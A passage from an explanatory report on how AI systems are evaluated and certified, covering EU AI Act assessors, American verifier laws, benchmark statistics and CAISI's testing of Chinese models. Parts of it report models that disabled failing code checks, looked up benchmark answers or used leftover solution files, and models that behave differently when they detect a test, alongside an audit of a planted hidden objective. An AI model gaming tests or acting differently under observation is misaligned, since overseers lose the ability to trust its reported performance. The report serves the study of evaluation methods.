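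The EU has been trying to fill this gap with harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU lists such a standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. They published one standard that month and were still developing the rest.

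The published standard covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. It is another standard for how a company works, so Jourdain's reason for not certifying performance still largely holds.

Metrology laboratories could help develop the missing methods. Article 15 of the AI Act requires the Commission to work with metrology and benchmarking authorities, among others, to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness. If standards bodies don't produce the standards, the Commission can write "common specifications", which carry the same legal presumption.

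### When EU law requires an outside assessor

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside assessment under other EU laws. Timelex's *Navigating Compliance Considerations Under the AI Act for AI-Driven Medical Devices* explains that AI imaging software falls into this group if medical device law requires a notified body to assess it. Other systems are high-risk because of how they are used, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists uses such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan.

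These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for listed uses by sixteen months and those for products by a year. In it, legislators said that late standards and the slow creation of national assessment systems had made compliance harder than expected. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

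The table shows who will assess different systems under the amended Act. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act with the changes marked.

| System | Who assesses it | From |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lung program that needs a notified body under medical device law | A notified body, which adds the AI Act's requirements to its usual assessment | 2 August 2028 |
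| Face recognition that identifies people at a distance, for a private company | The provider or a notified body, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| The same software for police or immigration authorities | As above, but a public market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body | 2 December 2027 |
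| Software that sorts CVs, scores exams or assesses loan applicants | The provider itself | 2 December 2027 |

The lung program therefore needs its CE mark under medical device law, but it does not need an assessment against the AI Act's high-risk requirements until August 2028. The amended Act lets the Commission limit those requirements for medical devices where product law already gives equivalent protection.

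If the rules applied today, providers of face recognition systems would have to use an outside assessor because the relevant standards don't exist. Once those standards appear, a company that follows them can assess itself, so better test methods may lead to fewer independent tests.

The rule for CV software is harder to defend. A rejected applicant usually can't tell whether the software treated them unfairly, and its maker has little commercial reason to look for such errors. But requiring outside assessments for all such systems would overwhelm the few organisations able to do them. The Act lets the Commission extend outside assessment to these uses later, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

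A notified body examines the provider's quality management and technical documents, which include the provider's own test results. It can ask for more tests, or run its own if it isn't satisfied with the provider's, so its assessment doesn't necessarily include an independent test. The provider must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but the Act doesn't specify what share of tumours lung software must find. If no standard sets the threshold, the provider proposes one and the notified body decides whether to accept it.

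### Notified bodies and the metrology laboratories

To become a notified body, an organisation applies to an authority in its own country. That authority checks the organisation and notifies the European Commission and the other member states. This step gives the process its name, according to the *Notification* page of the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur. The Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object if the applicant has an accreditation certificate, and two months if it relies on other evidence of its competence.

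Under the AI Act, a notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the organisation nor its assessment staff may help design or market high-risk AI, or provide consultancy services. The body must employ enough people who understand the relevant type of AI and its data, so that it can judge any work it subcontracts. It also needs liability insurance, unless the state takes on the liability.

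LNE already has a role in this system through its subsidiary GMED, as LNE's *CE marking of Medical Devices (MD) and In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices* explains. ANSM designated GMED for medical devices in 2020 and for in vitro diagnostics, such as blood tests, in 2021, according to LNE's *GMED, Notified Body under Regulation (EU) 2017/746* (2021). GMED was the only French notified body under the current medical device regulation until April 2024, when AFNOR Certification became the second.

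There is no sign so far that LNE or GMED has been designated under the AI Act itself, though only the Commission's public list can confirm this. Notified bodies for medical devices have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation. A notified body must be established in a member state, so NPL and NIST could become notified bodies only if their countries had an agreement with the EU that allowed it.

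If GMED does assess AI devices, a manufacturer could hire LNE to test its program and then ask GMED to approve it. Testing doesn't count as consultancy under the law, so this may well be allowed. But GMED's assessors would be judging evidence produced by their parent organisation, and would have to be as willing to reject it as anyone else's.

### Verifier laws in American states

The EU both designates assessors and requires some companies to use them. American states have so far tended to do one or the other. Kalkar and colleagues compare the new laws on "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), the American term for outside assessors of AI.

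California's SB 813 creates a state designation for organisations that can show expertise, independence and documented methods. Verifiers must have this designation by 2028, but AI companies do not have to hire a verifier. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

In California, well-qualified verifiers may have no clients. Illinois has the opposite problem. Its SB 315 requires annual audits covering catastrophic risks from 2028, but names no authority to decide which auditors are competent and independent enough. A developer could therefore choose a weak auditor, at least until someone challenged the choice.

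Neither law would require an assessment of the lung program, which the US Food and Drug Administration would regulate as a medical device. Connecticut's pilot scheme, passed in May 2026, is closer to the European approach because it covers AI systems in use. The state may select up to five verifiers. Participation is voluntary, but companies have a reason to take part because those that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This also makes the exact scope of a finding more important, because a company might rely on the finding in court after an accident the verifier never considered.

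### New versions, new hospitals and acceptable risk

Kalkar and colleagues propose that every finding come with an evaluation boundary, a written statement of what the evaluator assessed and where the conclusion applies. For the lung program, it might read:

- **System:** version 4.1, connected to the hospital's usual software for viewing scans
- **Purpose:** helping a radiologist look for tumours in adults, with the radiologist making the decision
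- **Inputs:** CT scans from two named models of scanner
- **Not assessed:** children, patients who have had lung surgery, and how often radiologists follow the program's advice

They would not let anyone automatically apply a finding to another hospital, workflow or group of patients, or apply it at all to a company or brand in general. They also want evaluators to reassess a system when its maker releases a new version.

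A new version can miss different tumours even if its overall score stays the same. Version 4.1 missed 16 of the 200 tumours. Suppose version 4.2 finds ten of those but misses ten others that version 4.1 caught. It still finds 92%, but radiologists who had learned where version 4.1 tends to fail would look for missed tumours in the wrong places.

The AI Act's rule is less strict than the one Kalkar and colleagues propose, because it requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification". Changes that a system learns while in use don't count as substantial if the provider planned them and described them at the first assessment. Without a substantial modification, a notified body's certificate can last up to five years for products and four for listed uses, and it can be renewed after a reassessment. The maker of the lung program might release a dozen small updates in that time, and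 a full legal assessment of each would be expensive. The rule's weakness is that it is hard to know whether a change to a neural network is minor without testing the result.

A laboratory could help here, because testing a new version costs much less than the original test. It already has the 2,000 scans and their reference answers, so it only has to run the program again and compare the outputs. It would need to replace some scans over time to keep the test reliable as it is reused. Testing the program at a new hospital costs more. If three radiologists each spent ten minutes on each of 500 new scans, they would need 250 hours in total. If only 50 of those scans contained tumours, the measured detection rate would still be uncertain by seven or eight percentage points either way.

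Nobody can afford to do this for every hospital, and Kalkar and colleagues don't ask for it. They object to assuming that findings transfer automatically. A hospital with the same scanners and similar patients can reasonably rely on the French results, but one that screens much younger people should ask for more evidence. Even at the original three hospitals, next year's patients weren't in the test, so every use of a finding involves some extrapolation.

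The CE mark applies much more widely, since it lets the manufacturer sell the program across the EU for its declared purpose. The AI Act addresses local differences partly by requiring data that reflect the places where people will use the system, as far as its purpose makes this necessary. Hospitals must also monitor the program's performance and follow its instructions, which must state its accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce it.

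A test finding can't determine how much risk is acceptable, even when it is applied only to the conditions tested. Suppose a health service screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have a tumour. At the tested setting, the program finds 92 of the tumours and flags 1,485 healthy people for further checks. A more sensitive setting might find five more tumours but flag another 1,485 healthy people, which would worry them and lead some to have a biopsy they didn't need.

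A laboratory can measure both settings, and a process auditor can check that the company considered the choice. The AI Act requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable" but sets no numerical limit. Jourdain thinks policymakers should set such criteria and LNE should then build them into its tests. Kalkar and colleagues also want lawmakers, not evaluators, to decide which risks call for regulation. Until lawmakers or standards bodies set a limit for lung software, the manufacturer will usually choose first, by setting the program's threshold, and a notified body will decide whether the manufacturer can defend that choice.

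## What changes when the system is a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model has no single bounded task, unlike a weeding robot, a face matcher or a program that reads lung scans. People use the large language models behind chatbots to draft contracts, fix software and explain chemical reactions, often through the same text box.

NIST tests general-purpose models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In Britain, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body separate from NPL, does this work. In France, LNE shares it with other organisations in the institute INESIA. The United States, Britain and France all belong to the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), previously called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

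### Where the usual method weakens

For the weeding robot, an evaluator could pick six influencing factors and count 4,096 combinations. Nobody can list all the factors for a chatbot, because its users decide what it is for. The coverage rate then has no known denominator, so an evaluator with 600 questions can't tell whether the questions cover 5% of the field of use or a billionth of it.

The usual response is to measure something narrower. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces NIST AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft guide that starts with defining the objective and choosing benchmarks to match it. The NAAIMES network's July 2026 guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, builds on that draft. Evaluators should decide in advance which ability they want to measure, such as answering graduate-level science questions, and state what they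 are leaving out.

A second NIST draft, AI 200-2, gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). This largely lets them return to testing a bounded task. A hospital can test whether a model summarises discharge letters correctly, and can list the conditions of use for that task, even though it can't test whether the model is good at everything.

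Discharge letters raise another difficulty, because each has many good summaries and no single reference answer. Grading summaries by hand is slow, so evaluators often have a second language model judge them against written criteria. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of the summaries that experts consider good and 20% of those they consider bad. A model that writes good summaries 60% of the time will score 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 20 = 65%, and one that writes them 80% of the time will score 80%, so the measured gap is 15 points when the true gap is 20.

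NAAIMES recommends that evaluators check the judge model against human graders on a representative sample. Evaluators can then use the judge's error rates to correct the scores, provided the rates are the same for both models being tested. If one model's confident style leads the judge to overrate its answers more often, a single correction won't work, so the sample needs answers from each model.

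Scores also depend on how the evaluator words the prompt, which tools the model can use, how much reasoning it may do before it answers, and how many attempts it gets. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving any task in a test, independently each time, and tries each task five times. Its average success rate is 30%. If a task counts as solved when at least one attempt succeeds, the model scores 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%. If at least three attempts must succeed, it scores 16%. A programmer who can check automatically whether code works might care most about the 83%, but someone who will act on the first answer needs the 30%.

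A clumsy prompt may lead an evaluator to underestimate the model, so NAAIMES recommends first experimenting with prompts and settings on questions that will not count toward the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for this tuning and the rest for the score, though larger tests can use a smaller share for tuning. The split stops evaluators from tuning the prompt to the final questions, but it makes the result less precise. In a test of 200 questions, only about 50 would be left for the score. If the model scored 70%, the standard error would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or 6.5 percentage points, twice what it would be with all 200.

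### Does the test measure the ability it names?

Metrologists define a quantity before they measure it. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* (CAISI, Quality Digest, 2026) says that many modern evaluations don't specify precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

DualChem is a set of 600 questions, built by the company Scale AI with CAISI, about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 models, which got roughly half the questions right on average, and that the best got about 67%. Models usually answered a question even when they recognised that it could have a harmful use.

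Scale's research lead said the team also wanted to study how much "uplift" a novice gets from a model, meaning help beyond what the person already knows. A score of 67% doesn't measure this. The novice might find the same facts in a textbook, so the model adds little, or might get every answer right on paper and then fail in the laboratory. To measure uplift, an evaluator has to compare people who have the model with people who have only another resource, such as internet search. On 24 November, CAISI opened for comment a draft guide on such evaluations, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

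A model can also get a right answer in the wrong way. NAAIMES lists models that searched for benchmark answers online, switched off the checks their code was failing, or found solution files left in the test environment. Evaluators can block internet access, but they also have to read records of what the model did. These records show intermediate steps, which makes the test closer to grey-box than black-box.

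*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), which five NPL scientists helped write, makes a broader criticism. It argues that benchmarks can show how often a system gives an accurate answer, but not how people will interpret and act on it. NPL's police test left the same gap because it measured the software without its operators. The gap is much wider for a chatbot, which may have millions of users with different purposes and no trained operator. The paper recommends adding field tests with ordinary users, along with red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail.

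### These questions, or all questions like them

Even a valid test contains only some of the questions it could have contained. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

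Suppose a model answers each of 100 test questions ten times. It always gets 60 right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets the other 20 right half the time. Its score is 70% in either sense, but the uncertainty is very different between the two.

For benchmark accuracy, the questions stay the same, so the only uncertainty comes from the 20 on which the model wavers:

standard error = √(20 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 10) / 100 = 0.007

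For generalized accuracy, a different set of questions could have come up. The evaluator therefore looks at how much the model's success rate varies from question to question. These 100 rates have a standard deviation of about 0.41:

standard error = 0.41 / √100 = 0.041

The model's true accuracy on these 100 questions is probably between 68.6% and 71.4%, while its accuracy on questions of this kind could be anywhere from about 62% to 78%. Another model that scores 74% is very likely better on these questions but may be no better on new ones. Running each question a thousand times would hardly narrow the wider range, for the same reason that NPL learned less from ten photographs of one volunteer than from ten volunteers.

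Keller and colleagues also try generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together, on 22 language models and three public tests. The method often gives narrower ranges but requires more assumptions about the data. It can also show differences that don't appear in average scores. According to NIST's summary of the report, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models tended to answer a given table question consistently, so their failures were concentrated in particular questions, but they were more likely to get a logic question right once and wrong the next time. Asking again would therefore reveal more of the logic errors than of the table errors.

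The analysis also showed that the question writers' difficulty labels in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. Either different questions are hard for people and for models, or some of the labels were wrong.

The weak point is the phrase "similar questions". NPL could describe the groups its volunteers came from, but nobody has a list of all possible science questions from which to draw 100 at random. The range of 62% to 78% allows for variation among exam questions written in much the same way, but not for the difference between an exam question and a problem that a chemist brings to the model at work.

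### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, shows how a state laboratory handles these difficulties. The model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can run it from the published weights, so CAISI (2026) ran it on rented processors in April and published the results on 1 May. CAISI used the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced the company's score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it had set the model up correctly.

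The table shows the share of tasks each model solved. The weights come from CAISI's decision to count five fields equally, and each test equally within its field.

| Test | Weight | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | 20% | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 10% | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
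| PortBench (translating programs) | 10% | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | 10% | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 10% | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 20% | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 6.7% | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 6.7% | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 6.7% | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

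CAISI combined these results with a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. It puts the abilities on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The predicted success rates are about 75% for Opus 4.6 and 93% for GPT-5.5 on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time.

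DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, an American model released about eight months earlier, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months. On the tests DeepSeek chose, its model had seemed about as capable as American models released two months before it. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

But the estimate depends heavily on the weights. DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, and was one point behind on GPQA-Diamond. It trailed by a wide margin on the hacking exercises, PortBench and the abstract puzzles, which together carry half the weight. CAISI also had to estimate the 32% for hacking from a subset of the tasks. Someone who wants help with mathematics would have little reason to consider DeepSeek eight months behind. The formula gives each model a single ability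 score, which can't show that a model is ahead in one field and behind in another.

DeepSeek's score fell by 30 points between the public software test and PortBench, which is secret. The score of GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar overall ability, fell by 32, so PortBench is probably just harder for models at that level. These two tests give no sign that DeepSeek in particular had seen the public questions (contamination), which could have explained its better results on public tests.

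Test settings also affected the scores. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, its software for running the model and its limit on how much text the model may process. CAISI kept the software and the text limit the same for every model, so its comparison between models is more reliable than the individual scores.

### An evaluator with a stake in the contest

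In the speech recognition tests of the 1980s, NIST scored rival teams and had no entry of its own. CAISI's position is less neutral. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's tasks as including tracking strategic competition with China on AI, protecting American AI from adversaries, and shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI. In its AI plan, the government also asks for evaluations of whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points, and the presentation lists no equivalent for American models.

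The objection is that an agency with these tasks has a reason to find Chinese models weak or dangerous. CAISI partly answers this by publishing its methods. Anyone can rerun the public tests on DeepSeek's model weights, check the formula or weight the five fields differently. But outsiders can't check PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps secret. Keeping a test secret protects it well against contamination but requires more trust in the evaluator.

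Some findings also favoured the Chinese companies. DeepSeek cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven tests for which CAISI compared costs. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called another Chinese model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. The model's overall abilities matched those of an American model from December, implying a six-month lag, and its hacking abilities matched those of one from February. An agency that simply wanted to belittle Chinese AI would probably not have published these findings. CAISI and Britain's institute assessed a third model together in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A second evaluator makes errors and slanted choices harder to hide, although Britain is an American ally.

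Readers can't tell from published methods whether CAISI chooses fairly which models to report on. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. The companies may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). These versions are useful because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to answer it. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI had renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

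NIST's presentation describes agreements under which CAISI shares its results confidentially with partners so that they can improve their safeguards. In NIST's list of CAISI's publications for 2026, all the evaluations of named models concern Chinese models, and American models appear in them mainly for comparison. The public therefore learns much more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of American ones, even if every published number is right.

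The centre's independence from the White House has also weakened. In the autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president's preferred term for AI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) quoted former officials who said the staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others think the move could bring the centre more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has no permanent director.

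The same article says that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking why in August. The centre either never stopped completely or has since resumed, because NIST's list includes an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released that month, and two more recent guidance documents. But Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August without disclosing the document or its metrics. Without those details, outsiders cannot assess the tests the way they can assess NIST's face recognition tests.

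### INESIA and the international network

In France, an institute called INESIA is to support regulation and assess the performance and security of models, including the "systemic" risks that the EU's AI Act attributes to the most capable ones. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate direct INESIA. LNE coordinates INESIA's technical work together with the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria and PEReN, the state's centre of expertise on digital regulation.

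LNE has long testing experience in this group, though mostly with bounded tasks. Even under the heading of general-purpose generative AI, it mainly advertises tests of transcription, translation, voice comparison and image recognition. It can give a firm error rate for each of these, but a model's translation score is little evidence of whether it would help someone write malware.

According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), INESIA advised the network's July meeting in Seoul that evaluators with limited resources should first establish what decision their work will inform and which results would change it. They should then run quick tests and investigate further only where those show something. This is sensible for a laboratory that can't test everything, but it increases the risk of missing a rare or well-hidden fault.

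The network's members have also tested models together. Adan and colleagues examined who did what in the three joint exercises the network has published. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute designed tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. The EU's AI Office ran tests that others had designed.

This division of work affects measurement as well as fairness. When metrology institutes compare their standards, each measures the same object independently, and the spread of their results shows how much the result depends on the laboratory. A joint AI test can show this only if several institutes run the same model separately. Otherwise, it may produce better questions in more languages without showing whether another institute would get the same score.

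The July guidance could make such comparisons easier, because evaluators following it would record the model version, hosting company, prompts and all other settings. But it covers only tests with automatic grading and doesn't address how to interpret the results. It also excludes studies of uplift, attempts to break a model's safeguards and measurements of how a model is inclined to behave, which are the subjects on which governments most need answers about dangerous models.

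### When the evidence belongs to the developer

Some models behave differently when they detect a test, so black-box findings about them may apply only to their behavior during tests. An evaluator can look for other evidence, but most of it belongs to the developer.

Suppose a developer reports that its models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended, and asks an outside evaluator to review the report. The evaluator could read the internal records and test results behind it, including examples left out of the public version. These might show that the developer's monitoring misses more than the report suggests. If the records show no problems, the evaluator still has to judge whether the developer's methods would have found them.

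Better access can therefore correct a favourable impression without producing a firm conclusion. The researchers in Anthropic's auditing experiment knew whether a team had found the hidden objective because they had planted it, but someone reviewing a real model has no known answer to check against.

CAISI could give DeepSeek's ability as 800 ± 28 because it measured how often the model solves certain tasks. METR had to judge how models might behave in situations that have not arisen, and no set of scored questions represents those situations. METR agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. That reason will weaken as models improve, so METR can't simply apply its conclusion about the July models to their successors.
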